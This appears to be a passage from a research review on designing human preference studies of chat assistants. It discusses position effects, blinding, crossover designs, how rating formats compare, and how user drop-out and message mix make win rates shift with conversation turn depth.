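Reassigning the sides does not stop earlier replies from influencing later ones through the conversation text. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model's earlier replies anchor its later ones, so that an early misunderstanding can persist after the user corrects it. On maths problems chosen because GPT-5-mini often failed them in multi-turn form, deleting the model's own earlier messages raised its accuracy from 60% to 85%. When two assistants share a conversation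 history, a misleading reply that wins the first turn can affect the later replies of both.

### How large the position effect is in people

Few published studies measure the position effect in human raters. None of those below isolates it at successive turns of a conversation, and several cannot separate it from other causes.

The largest position effect comes from code completion, not chat. Copilot Arena is a code editor add-on that shows two suggestions, one above the other, in random order. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time. Users pressed Tab to accept the top suggestion and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. Reflex probably doesn't fully explain the result, because users spent a median of six seconds before accepting the top suggestion and nine before accepting the bottom one. The 86% figure is a poor guide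 to chat studies in which a vote for either side takes one click.

Even when the order is random, an effect this strong dilutes the preference the researcher wants to measure. If 72% of users took the top suggestion without comparing and the other 28% compared fairly, the top one would win 86% of the time. A model that won 70% of the real comparisons would then have an overall win rate of only 56%. Random order keeps the ranking correct, but the gaps between models shrink. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model without a side term, so the gaps in their ranking are probably too small. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) deals with the problem by keeping only votes for the second suggestion, which by Chi and colleagues' figure throws away about six votes in seven.

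The largest count for chat comes from compar:IA, where *What Wins a Vote?* reports that model A won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes. If the labels A and B still match the positions users saw, this rules out an average position effect of more than about a third of a percentage point. But the paper links the even split to the "balanced construction" of the data release without explaining how the compilers balanced it. If they reassigned the labels after the votes, the split would be even whatever users preferred. In addition, about 89% of the votes followed a single turn.

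Reassigned labels can mislead people who reuse preference data. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined three sets of human choices and reassigned the labels at random. This was sensible for their purpose, but the labels no longer show where a reply appeared.

An uneven split can mislead too, because the better replies may be mostly in one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Response 2 won 53% of the decided tasks, which would make δ about 3 points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that the later reply may have left a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The annotators had also rated each reply separately for helpfulness, and those ratings favoured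 Response 2 by a similar amount (39.3% against 33.9%). This fits the stronger-models explanation, though reading order could have affected the ratings as well. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models and people understand persuasion, the correct answer was usually second for the human participants, so how often they chose each position partly reflects how often they were right.

A cleaner test gives the same rater the same pair twice, with the sides swapped. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 online workers, each of whom judged 15 pairs in both orders. Someone who chose at random would pick the first position both times for 25% of pairs and the last position both times for another 25%. The workers picked whichever position they favored more both times for 20% of pairs. Koo and colleagues count this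 as bias, but raters who changed their minds could produce the same result. A clear gap between the shares for the two positions would be evidence of a position effect, but the paper gives only the larger share for people.

Raters often change their verdicts even when the replies stay on the same sides. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged identical pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Researchers should therefore compare any swap test with a repeat that keeps the original order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped and found that human verdicts were over 90% consistent on average. This suggests that position had little effect, at least in that task.

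These results suggest that the effect in ordinary chat comparisons is a few points at most, but the evidence is limited. Better evidence would be easy to get, because any study that randomised the sides and recorded them can report how often the left reply won, pooled over all pairs of assistants.

Language models acting as judges have much larger position effects than human raters, so findings about them may not apply to people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges of overall quality chose the first position in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 5.4%, a gap consistent with a position effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of model choices and found that order decided 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. One GPT-3.5 judge chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

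*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position effect was most noticeable between models of similar quality and could almost disappear when one was much better. People may well show the same pattern, since a rater who sees little difference between two replies has little besides position to go on. If so, an average over all pairs would understate the effect for closely matched models.

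### Hiding which assistant is which

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing which assistant wrote which reply. Without it, a rater who knows the brand may vote on its reputation, and one who only recognises the same assistant from turn to turn can carry an early impression forward even when the sides change. In the example of the better opening, if the loyal fifth of raters followed A's style instead of its side, A would win 53% of later turns under either scheme.

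Names are the easiest clue to remove. Arena, compar:IA and Showdown all hide them until the user has voted. Koo and colleagues tested how much names affect model judges by showing each pair of replies in both orders. GPT-4 picked the same position both times for 23% of pairs with anonymous labels and 79% with real names. They did not run this test on people, because they thought names were unlikely to affect them, but that seems doubtful for well-known brands.

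Assistants can also reveal their names, for instance when a user asks who made them. The rules on the voting page reproduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) exclude a vote if the conversation reveals a model's identity. This is reasonable, but it removes a larger share of long conversations than of short ones. If each turn independently had a 2% chance of revealing an identity, the rule would exclude 2% of one-turn conversations and about 11% of six-turn ones. A study of turn depth should therefore report how many conversations it excluded at each length.

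Speed is another clue. If each reply appears as the assistant writes it, the rater soon learns which side is faster. Copilot Arena holds both suggestions back until the slower one is ready, while Scale AI starts both replies together and adjusts for loading time in the analysis. Holding replies back blinds the rater better, but it removes a difference that users would notice in daily use, so the win rate reflects only the text.

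Formatting is harder to hide. Some assistants habitually use bold text, headings or emoji, and a rater can spot the habit within a turn or two. *What Wins a Vote?* found that, in the compar:IA data, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 29% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% once the analysis accounted for which model wrote each reply, so much of the raw association came from stable differences between models. A researcher could strip the formatting from every reply, but would then be testing something that users never see.

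Blinding probably weakens as people use a site. Most services reveal the models' names after each vote, and Copilot Arena also gives users a history of their votes, so regular users can learn to recognize each model's writing. Researchers can check for this by asking raters at the end whether the reply they chose at turn six came from the same assistant as the one they chose at turn one. If "same" and "different" are equally likely to be correct, raters who guess will be right about 50% of the time. With 100 raters, 60 correct answers would be just enough for a Wilson interval to exclude 50%.

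### Talking to one assistant after the other

In some studies, people finish a conversation with one assistant before starting the next, so the order of the assistants matters in the same way that side does in other studies. Smith and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a primacy effect, in which early information has more influence on the overall judgement, and a recency effect, in which the latest information does. Recency is stronger when people judge immediately, so a verdict given straight after the second conversation may favour the second assistant. The first assistant can also change the standard people use to rate the second.

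The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the raters talk to A and then B, and the other half to B and then A. Suppose A's win rate would be p without an order effect, and coming second raises an assistant's win rate by ε points. A then wins p − ε in the first group and p + ε in the second, which average to p. The groups should be equal in size, or the analyst should give their win rates equal weight.

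This works only if each assistant has the same influence on the conversation that follows it. In the dinner example from the start of this report, B asks how long the rater has to cook and A doesn't. A rater who talks to B first will probably tell A about the half hour straight away, which helps A. A rater who starts with A learns nothing that helps B. If the assistants are otherwise equal and this help raises A's win rate by 10 points, A wins 50% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The crossover average is 55%, so A appears better because of B's question.

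Two groups are not enough to detect this error, because a general advantage for the second conversation could produce the same two win rates. The researcher can add one group that unknowingly talks to assistant A twice and another that does the same with assistant B, starting a new conversation each time. Any consistent preference for the first or second conversation in these groups must come from the order, and a difference between the groups would suggest that the effect of order depends on the assistant. The extra groups cost money and don't contribute directly to the win rate, so they make most sense in a pilot.

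Another design lets raters move between two open chats. In *HAL* (2026), a study of how human-like chatbots seem, participants saw two chatbots side by side in random order and had to exchange at least two turns with each before comparing them. Random placement does not control which chatbot a participant talks to first or for longer. Researchers using this design should record the order and length of the chats so they can check whether the chatbot tried last won more often.

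## Experiments that compare ways of asking

Researchers can measure how much a study's format matters by running several formats on the same assistants. Smith and colleagues did this at Facebook AI Research with four chatbots that are long obsolete. The chatbots' win rates are only of historical interest, but the differences found between formats are still useful evidence about the formats.

### Five methods and four chatbots

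Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with three other chatbots that each differed from it in one respect. BlenderBot 3B was trained on Reddit discussions and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on a smaller set of purpose-built conversations. In the length pair, the other chatbot was the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens long. In the size pair, it was a version with 90 million parameters. In the fine-tuning pair, it was a model of the same size with only the Reddit training.

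Paid online workers in the United States judged the chatbots in five ways:

- **Per-turn comparison.** A worker chose between two replies at each of six turns, with a shared history.
- **Whole-conversation comparison of human chats.** A worker used the Acute-Eval method to compare two conversations between people and chatbots.
- **Whole-conversation comparison of self-chats.** A worker did the same with conversations that each chatbot had held with a copy of itself.
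- **Single-chatbot marks.** A worker chatted with one chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting.
- **Single-chatbot final scores.** The same worker then scored the chatbot from 1 to 5.

In each comparison session, workers answered one of three questions: which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, or which was more interesting. To put all five methods on one scale, the researchers drew random samples of single-chatbot ratings and counted how often one chatbot scored higher than the other. The table gives BlenderBot 3B's win rates on the preference question.

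| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn, share of turns 2–6 | 67% | 52% | 82% |
| Per-turn, winner-takes-all, turns 2–6 | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Whole conversation, human chats | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Whole conversation, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single-chatbot marks, turns 3–6 | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single-chatbot final scores | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The method that separated the models most widely depended on how they differed: whole-conversation comparison for length, final scores for size, and per-turn comparison for fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are obvious when workers see two conversations side by side but easy to miss when they see only one chatbot. They also suggest that a nonsensical reply stands out more to the person who has just written the previous message than to someone reading the chat later.

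Results differed most between the formats on which chatbot in the fine-tuning pair sounded more human. BlenderBot 3B won 84% of turns 2–6 in the per-turn sessions but only 54% of the whole-conversation ratings on human chats. Whole-conversation comparisons averaged 324 ratings, too few to distinguish 54% from an even split.

The cause of this gap is unclear because the two formats differ in three ways. The per-turn raters judged single replies in conversations they had taken part in, and both chatbots continued from a shared history. BlenderBot 3B won most turns, so it had written most of that history, and the Reddit-only model had to continue a conversation in BlenderBot 3B's style. The whole-conversation raters judged complete chats that they had only read, in which each chatbot had its own history. A study would have to change one of these features at a time to show which one matters.

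### Which changes between turns survive

BlenderBot 3B's per-turn win rate usually rose after the first turn. The conversation counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

| Pair and question | Conversations | Turn 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, preference | 43 | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
| Length, human | 29 | 38% | 72% | 69% | 62% | 72% | 62% |
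| Length, interesting | 32 | 59% | 62% | 72% | 78% | 69% | 69% |
| Size, preference | 39 | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |
| Size, human | 24 | 29% | 58% | 50% | 46% | 67% | 58% |
| Size, interesting | 29 | 31% | 59% | 62% | 52% | 45% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning, preference | 27 | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning, human | about 97 | 69% | 73% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning, interesting | 27 | 52% | 59% | 89% | 74% | 67% | 85% |

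The number of ratings per turn averages about 38 but varies widely, with a minimum of 24. Each row's sample size can be estimated more closely from its rounded percentages. For the row with win rates of 26, 56, 51, 54, 38 and 62%, the smallest sample that fits is 39 conversations, with 10, 22, 20, 21, 15 and 24 wins. Seven of the other rows fit samples of 24 to 43 conversations, and these counts also reproduce the published winner-takes-all rates. Given these counts, the reported average implies about 97 conversations for the fine-tuning pair on humanness. Most cells therefore contain only about 30 ratings, and their 95% intervals are more than 30 points wide unless the win rate is far from 50%.

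BlenderBot 3B did worse at turn one than on average over turns two to six in all nine rows, and in four of them the difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. In the size pair on the preference question, it won 26% of first turns (interval 15% to 41%) and 52% of later ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because BlenderBot 3B opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than its smaller rival. This is plausible, since every conversation began with the worker's "Hi!", but they did not test it. They could have tested it by looking only at sessions in which both first replies contained a greeting or neither did.

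There is little evidence of any change after turn one. The size pair's win rate fell to 38% at turn five and rose to 62% at turn six, but both intervals include 50%. The two turns differ by about two standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest swing among several noisy estimates. A joint test of whether the win rate changed over turns two to six gives a p-value of 0.33.

The fine-tuning pair's win rate on humanness is the best candidate for a change in later turns, rising from 73% at turn two to 90% at turn three. The joint test for that row gives a p-value of 0.02, which is not significant after correcting for nine rows. The win rate on interestingness rose similarly, so the fine-tuned model's lead may not have fully developed until the third turn. The length pair's rise on the preference question, from 56% at turn two to 74% at turn five, is also compatible with a constant win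 rate.

### Why winner-takes-all widens a lead

An assistant that wins slightly more than half the turns will win a larger majority of conversations. If it wins each of five turns independently with probability p, the chance that it wins at least three is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

With p = 67%, this is about 80%. The effect grows with the number of turns. An assistant that wins 60% of turns would win 68% of five-turn conversations and 83% of 21-turn ones, even though its replies are no better in the longer conversations. So winner-takes-all rates from conversations of different lengths are not comparable.

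This arithmetic explains part of the gap between the two formats in the fine-tuning pair. The winner-takes-all rate was 93% (about 25 wins in 27 conversations), and the whole-conversation rate was 70%. About half of that 23-point gap comes from converting an 82% share of turns into a share of conversations. The other half could reflect a real difference between the formats.

The observed winner-takes-all rate in the length pair was 74%, not 80%, probably because wins clustered within conversations. If some workers consistently preferred long replies and others short ones, extra turns would raise the winner-takes-all rate less. If each conversation had one chatbot that won every turn, the per-turn and winner-takes-all rates would both be 67%. A correlation of about 0.15 between turns would produce 74%.

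With only 43 conversations, this shortfall could easily be chance, but most of the other rows also show a shortfall. If turns were independent, BlenderBot 3B would be expected to win about 280 of the 347 conversations across all nine comparisons, but it won about 268. This suggests that treating turns as independent makes per-turn win rates look more precise than they are, though probably not by a large factor in these data.

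Winner-takes-all scoring can raise the win rate while weakening the evidence. In the length pair, BlenderBot 3B won 145 of 215 turns (67%), which is 5.1 standard errors above an even split if the turns are independent and about 4.0 if their correlation is 0.15. Under winner-takes-all, the same choices become 32 wins in 43 conversations (74%), which is 3.2 standard errors above an even split, because this method counts a 3–2 win the same as a 5–0 win.

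Smith and colleagues' own checks are consistent with this. They split the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of paid work. The standard deviation of the win rate between blocks was 8 to 11 points for the share of turns and 13 to 24 points for winner-takes-all. They also counted single turns in their estimates of paid time, because winner-takes-all worked less well.

### Whether a higher win rate means a better method

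Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot 3B to be the better chatbot in every pair, so they call a method more sensitive when it gives BlenderBot 3B a higher win rate. That expectation is reasonable for the fine-tuning pair, because a chatbot trained on conversations should hold better ones. It is doubtful for the size pair, because an earlier comparison of those two chatbots, using self-chats, found no significant difference. The per-turn rate of 52% could therefore mean either that the method missed a real difference or that the two chatbots are almost equally good.

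The assumption is also circular for reply length. If reading replies side by side makes people notice length more than they would in ordinary use, whole-conversation comparison exaggerates their preference for longer replies, and Smith and colleagues' standard counts that exaggeration as sensitivity.

The researchers also chose which turns to analyse after seeing the results. They dropped turn one from the per-turn comparisons, and turns one and two from the single-chatbot marks, to maximise the separation between chatbots. For the size pair on the preference question, dropping turn one moves BlenderBot 3B from 48% to 52%, which changes the apparent leader, though neither figure differs significantly from 50%. The whole-conversation methods had no comparable adjustment, since readers still saw the opening replies, so the comparison between methods somewhat favours the per-turn ones.

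Researchers may have good reasons to leave out an opening turn that contains only greetings, but they should decide this before they see the win rates, and they should report the omitted turn. Someone who opens a chat with "Hi!" may really prefer an assistant that greets them back, and in the size pair, the win rate was furthest from 50% at turn one.

A fairer test of sensitivity would use pairs for which the correct result is already known. Researchers could compare an assistant with itself, where any method should give a win rate of about 50%, to measure how often a method finds a difference that doesn't exist. They could also compare the assistant with a copy that has deliberately added faults, such as forgetting what the user said two turns earlier, to measure how many ratings a method needs to detect a fault that everyone agrees is bad.

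### The weight of the last replies

Smith and colleagues had workers chat with a single chatbot, mark each reply, and then give a final score. To see which replies mattered most for that score, they regressed it on the marks from each of the six turns. Marks from later turns tended to have larger coefficients, which suggests a recency effect.

If people give late replies more weight, a person's final verdict will differ from the average of their own ratings for each turn. Compared with that average, the final verdict would favor an assistant that starts badly and recovers over one that starts well and then repeats itself.

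The evidence for recency is only suggestive, because the regression cannot separate a recency effect from the effect of what happened in the conversation. A worker who marks down the sixth reply may be reacting to its contradiction of the second, so that rating would already reflect the whole conversation. The finding also comes from people who rated one chatbot at a time. Raters comparing two finished conversations can reread the beginning, so memory should matter less.

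### Scores against comparisons at equal sample size

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared rating formats without assuming which chatbot was best. Students held 400 conversations, averaging about 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Trained online workers judged them on eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality. Some workers scored every reply from 1 to 5, some scored the whole conversation, and some compared two conversations side by side.

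The researchers then counted how many differences between chatbots each format could detect with 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 pairs of conversations for the comparisons. Four chatbots make six pairs, so with eight qualities there were 48 possible differences. At the 5% level, scoring every reply detected 26, scoring whole conversations detected 18, and comparing conversations detected 6. If the chatbots were all equal, about two or three results would be significant by chance, so the comparisons revealed very little.

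This is a poor result for whole-conversation comparison and seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' finding that people compare more accurately than they score. But each comparison carries less information than a pair of scores, which can matter more with only 32 pairs. The scores were also quick to collect, at a median of 2.8 minutes per conversation, against 4.4 for comparisons and 19.9 for scoring every reply. The result fits Smith and colleagues' size pair, where final scores gave the widest separation.

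Finch and colleagues left out per-turn comparison because a controlled version requires both chatbots to reply to the same history, which ordinary conversations with separate chatbots do not provide. Their study therefore cannot show whether the per-turn format would have worked better.

### People who chatted and people who only read

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compares readers' verdicts on some of the same conversations with those of the students who had held them. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For choices of which conversation in a pair had better overall quality, alpha was 0.47 between two online workers who read the pair and 0.16 between a worker and the student who had held the conversations.

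Part of that drop may come from differences between students and online workers. Participants agreed somewhat more, at 0.32, with other students who only read the conversations, but there were only eight of these readers. The evidence supports Smith and colleagues' caution about readers' verdicts but doesn't show which group is right. Participants know what they wanted from the conversation, while readers are less involved and may more easily notice a factual error or a contradiction.

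Low agreement on single conversations matters less if the disagreements cancel out in the overall results. They mostly did for scores, where changing the raters only slightly altered the differences between chatbots, except when the raters were a group of three chatbot developers. Results from pairwise comparisons changed more, so a win rate from students who chat is not interchangeable with one from workers who read, even when both groups answer the same question about the same conversations.

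### Forcing a choice after every message

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) criticise Smith and colleagues for assuming in advance which chatbot was better. Their study, at Amazon, compared two ways of asking within the per-turn format. Workers chatted for at least ten turns with pairs of chatbots built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one version, they had to pick one of two replies. In the other, they selected every reply they found appropriate, which could be both or neither. If they selected neither, the conversation continued from a random reply or one they wrote themselves.

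With forced choice, the main chatbot won 61–62% of comparisons against each of its three rivals. In the select-all version, it won 53–58% after excluding ties. Liu and colleagues suggest that forced choice may exaggerate a difference when two replies are equally good or bad. That can happen only if workers consistently favour one chatbot when the replies seem about equal. If they chose at random in those cases, forced choice would push the win rate towards 50%. The gap between the two versions may also be noise, since each forced-choice result came from only about 20 conversations.

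Liu and colleagues also conclude that forced choice needs only 30% as many turns as select-all, 196 instead of 667. This comparison is misleading because 196 turns are enough to detect a 20-point gap between the two chatbots (a 60–40 split), while 667 are enough to detect a 10-point gap. To detect a 10-point gap (a 55–45 split), forced choice would need about 780 turns, more than select-all.

The researchers checked whether turns in the same conversation were independent by measuring how often workers chose the same chatbot twice in a row. The gaps between chatbots did not grow consistently, so they treated the turns as independent. But this check cannot rule out clustering, because if some workers consistently favor A and others B, both chatbots win twice in a row more often without the gap between them growing. With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between ratings in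 the same conversation, 199 turns would provide only as much information as about 70 independent ratings, and a win rate of 62% would be barely distinguishable from an even split.

The study also adds to the scarce evidence on position effects. Workers selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%, which total more than 100% because workers could select both. Each figure is about 3 points from the average, a small effect similar to those in other chat studies. The researchers had already removed conversations in which a worker always chose the same position.

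When workers saw only one reply at a time, the smaller GPT-2 model had the highest approval, at 94%, against 87% for the larger version that beat it in all three pairwise settings. Each figure came from 12 or 13 conversations, so clustering alone might explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues suspect that some workers approved everything, which is hard to detect with only one reply to judge.

### One conversation with five chatbots

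*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extended the shared-history format to five chatbots. A user writes a message, sees five anonymous replies in random order and picks the best, which is then added to every chatbot's conversation history. Each pick earns the chatbot a point, and a rating system designed for multiplayer games turns the points into a ranking. The researchers tested five English and five Chinese chatbots with 20 students, and compared the rankings with average scores from another group of raters.

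In both languages, their method ranked the chatbots in the same order as the scores did. Their version of Arena's format put two of the ten English pairs and one of the ten Chinese pairs in the wrong order. It also took longer, at about 665 minutes for 2,000 English replies compared with 250 for their method.

The time saving is convincing, because one choice covers five chatbots and the user has only one conversation to follow. The accuracy advantage is less certain. In English, the correlation with the scores was 0.98 for the new method and 0.55 for the Arena format, but with only five chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from about −0.65 to 0.96. The scores are also a debatable standard, since a preference ranking might differ from them for good reasons.

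Ma and colleagues also tested the five Chinese chatbots without a shared history. Each chatbot continued from its own replies, but the user still wrote one message for all five. The correlation with the scores fell from 0.99 to 0.88, and the chatbot that won the first turn was significantly more likely to win later ones. Ma and colleagues call this cascading bias. The user answers the winning reply, so the other chatbots receive a message that makes little sense in their own conversations.

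This is a concern for HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues also sent identical messages to assistants with separate histories. Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that this design may favor whichever chatbot wins the first turn. But the same pattern would appear if that chatbot were simply better. A stronger test would randomly choose which reply the user answers and check whether the chatbot that wrote it does better at the next turn.

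When Ma and colleagues limited the English conversations to one or two turns, they could not reproduce the full ranking, because some chatbots gave good opening replies but continued poorly. This is the clearest sign among these experiments that turn depth can change which chatbot ranks higher, although the chatbots were much weaker than current assistants.

### Comparisons of formats with newer models

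Few experiments have compared ways of asking raters to judge current chat assistants. *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (2025) notes that little research has examined whether the choice of method affects results. Most of the newer evidence comes from single answers or longer documents, where turn depth is not a factor.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) shows how much seeing a second reply can affect judgments of single answers. Annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, either one at a time or with both in view. The researchers turned the scores into wins, losses and ties, and the two procedures gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. If the three outcomes were equally common, random answers would differ 67% of the time. The paper suggests that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see two replies together, though some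 of the disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency.

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) found human comparisons reliable and cost-effective relative to scoring answers one at a time. It collected 47,320 comparisons of answers that people or language models had written from retrieved documents. Finch and colleagues may have found the opposite because their raters had a much heavier task, comparing two long conversations on eight qualities.

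When models are good, scores can also bunch near the top of the scale, which makes the models hard to tell apart. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well models propose hypotheses, and 95–98% of its scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher on a five-point scale. Head-to-head comparisons still separated the models. The two methods produced roughly the same order but disagreed on roughly 9–24% of pairs, depending on the field. Finch and colleagues' study would not have revealed this advantage of comparisons because its chatbots were weaker.

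The instructions raters follow may matter as much as whether they score or compare answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes human comparisons of two systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Assessors who judged the answers as a whole preferred one system on 13 of 17 topics (p = 0.006). Another batch of assessors listed the facts a good answer should contain before comparing the answers, and their result by topic was inconclusive (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence that the instructions made a difference, because the batches covered different topics and a significant result may not differ much from a non-significant one. It would be easy to repeat the experiment using the same topics with both sets of instructions.

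## Why a win rate can change with turn depth

A study may find that assistant A wins 50% of ratings at turn one and 65% at turn six, with enough ratings to rule out chance. A may cope better with long conversations, but its win rate would also rise if raters needed several turns to notice a difference that was there from the start, if people's later messages suited A better than their opening ones, if the conversations in which A does badly ended early, or if B had to continue from replies that A wrote. Smith and colleagues found that their turn curves changed clearly only after the opening greeting. They fixed every conversation at six turns, which rules out early endings but none of the other explanations.

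### Conversations that end early

In a hypothetical study of 200 conversations, raters choose between A and B at every turn. In 100 conversations, people ask a quick question and stop after turn two, and A wins 40% of turns. In the other 100, people work on something longer, such as a letter, and continue to turn six, and A wins 60% of turns.

| Turn | Ratings | Short conversations | Long conversations | All conversations |
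|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 to 6, each | 100 | none left | 60% | 60% |

A's overall win rate rises by ten points after turn two only because the short conversations have ended and no longer count toward the average. Nothing changes within any conversation. A trend test that treats the 800 ratings as independent finds an increase of about 2.5 points a turn, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A larger study would make it look even more certain, mistakenly, that A improves as conversations go on. Clustered standard errors don't solve this, because they adjust the estimate's precision but don't account for the change in which conversations are averaged.

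The usual remedy is to follow only the conversations that reach turn six. A's win rate in these stays at 60% throughout, which correctly shows that A does not gain on B in later turns. But this discards half the conversations, and the 60% applies only to people with longer tasks. Across all conversations, A's win rate is 50% if each conversation counts equally and 55% if each rating does, because a long conversation supplies three times as many ratings as a short one. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026), which edits models' earlier replies and replays the conversations, averages the effects within each conversation and then across conversations. A preference study should do the same if its aim is to describe users rather than replies.

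Following only the long conversations can also make a win rate appear to change with turn depth when it doesn't. Suppose A and B are equally good at every turn, but B's replies tend to resolve the user's request while A's tend to end with a question. When B wins both of the first two turns, half of the users stop, and all other conversations continue. Out of 200 conversations, about 50 start with two wins for B, so 25 end and 175 continue. A won turn one in 100 of those 175, or 57%, but wins only 50% from turn three onwards. A's win rate in the long conversations therefore falls by seven points, while its win rate across all conversations correctly stays at 50%.

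Reporting both curves is therefore safest. If they differ, the analyst can try to correct for who left. In the example with B's settling replies, 25 conversations that opened with two wins for B did continue, and counting each of them twice makes up for the 25 that ended. A's win rate at turn one is then 50% again. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each conversation's weight is one divided by its estimated chance of continuing. It works only if the study recorded whatever made people leave and some conversations of each kind went on. The quick questions had no reason to go past turn two and all ended there, so weighting cannot show how A would have done on them at turn six.

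### Simulated users who leave

There is little direct evidence on how drop-out relates to win rates, and it comes from simulation. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant and had a language model play the user in conversations with seven assistants. After each reply, the simulated user rated its experience on four scales, such as progress towards its goal, and either continued or left. Another model, trained on real users' choices, then compared the conversations in pairs. The win rate was 16.7% for abandoned conversations and 47.6% in pairs where the simulated user abandoned neither conversation.

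The definition of abandonment accounts for some of this gap. A conversation counted as abandoned only if the simulated user stopped early and had rated its progress at 1 or 2 out of 5. Any sensible judge would mark most of these conversations down. Abandonment was rare, at 1.6% to 4.7% of conversations depending on the assistant. If 5% of an assistant's conversations won 16.7% of comparisons and the rest won 47.6%, leaving out the 5% would raise its win rate by only 1.5 points.

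People also leave because they got what they wanted. Among the seven assistants, Claude Opus 4.8 had both the most abandoned conversations (47) and the most satisfied exits (152). Satisfied exits remove the best-served users from later turns, so drop-out can either raise or lower an assistant's win rate at those turns. An assistant's style may also affect how long people stay. Opus 4.8 ended 67% of its first replies with a routine offer to continue, compared with 35% for the next-highest assistant, and assistants that made more such offers had more early endings (correlation 0.83). Hong and colleagues warn that this correlation may come from the way the simulator decides when to stop, and with only seven assistants, a single extreme one can produce most of a correlation.

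The judge was checked against people more carefully than in most such studies. On 800 pairs of replies where real users had picked the one they preferred, it agreed with the user 77% of the time, or 82% when it also had a short profile of the user. Ten human annotators averaged 83%. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on single replies, but the 16.7% figure comes from comparing whole conversations.

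The simulated exits are a weak guide to how many real users would leave, or why. Hong and colleagues compared the simulated users with 150 real sessions on feedback signals, content and style, but none of these measures directly tests whether a simulated user leaves when a real one would. Showing the simulator examples of real users' messages made its language more realistic for 11 of 12 underlying models, but improved the match with users' explicit feedback, such as likes and dislikes, for only 3 of 10.

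### Later messages ask for different things

Unlike an opening message, later messages often refer to something already in the conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied 350 real conversations of five to ten turns. A language model classified 36.4% of the user messages as new requests that an assistant could answer without seeing the earlier conversation.

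This shift alone can make a win rate change with turn depth. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons on new requests and 50% on follow-ups. It will win 70% at turn one, where every message is a new request, and about 57% at a later turn where 36% of messages are new requests. A's win rate on each type of message stays the same throughout, but a reader who saw only the overall win rate would conclude that A gets worse in long conversations.

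*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports win rates by turn depth. It compares ways of editing the conversation history before a single model replies, rather than comparing two assistants. In the default method, an analyser infers what the user wants from their messages alone, then checks the model's earlier replies. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with a clean statement of the task. The study used real conversations from the public WildChat collection, with GPT-5-mini writing the replies and another copy of it judging them.

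| User's message | Edited history preferred to full history |
|---|---|
| New request | 87.5% |
| Feedback on an earlier reply | 83.3% |
| Other continuation | 80.6% |

Each judged condition covered only about 175 turns, so differences of seven points or less between message types could easily be chance. Message type made a clearer difference for the cruder method of deleting all the model's earlier replies. Deletion helped on new requests and feedback, but the full history won on other continuations, where the user was building on what the model had written. If a system wins on one kind of message and loses on another, its win rate will change with turn depth whenever the mix of messages does.

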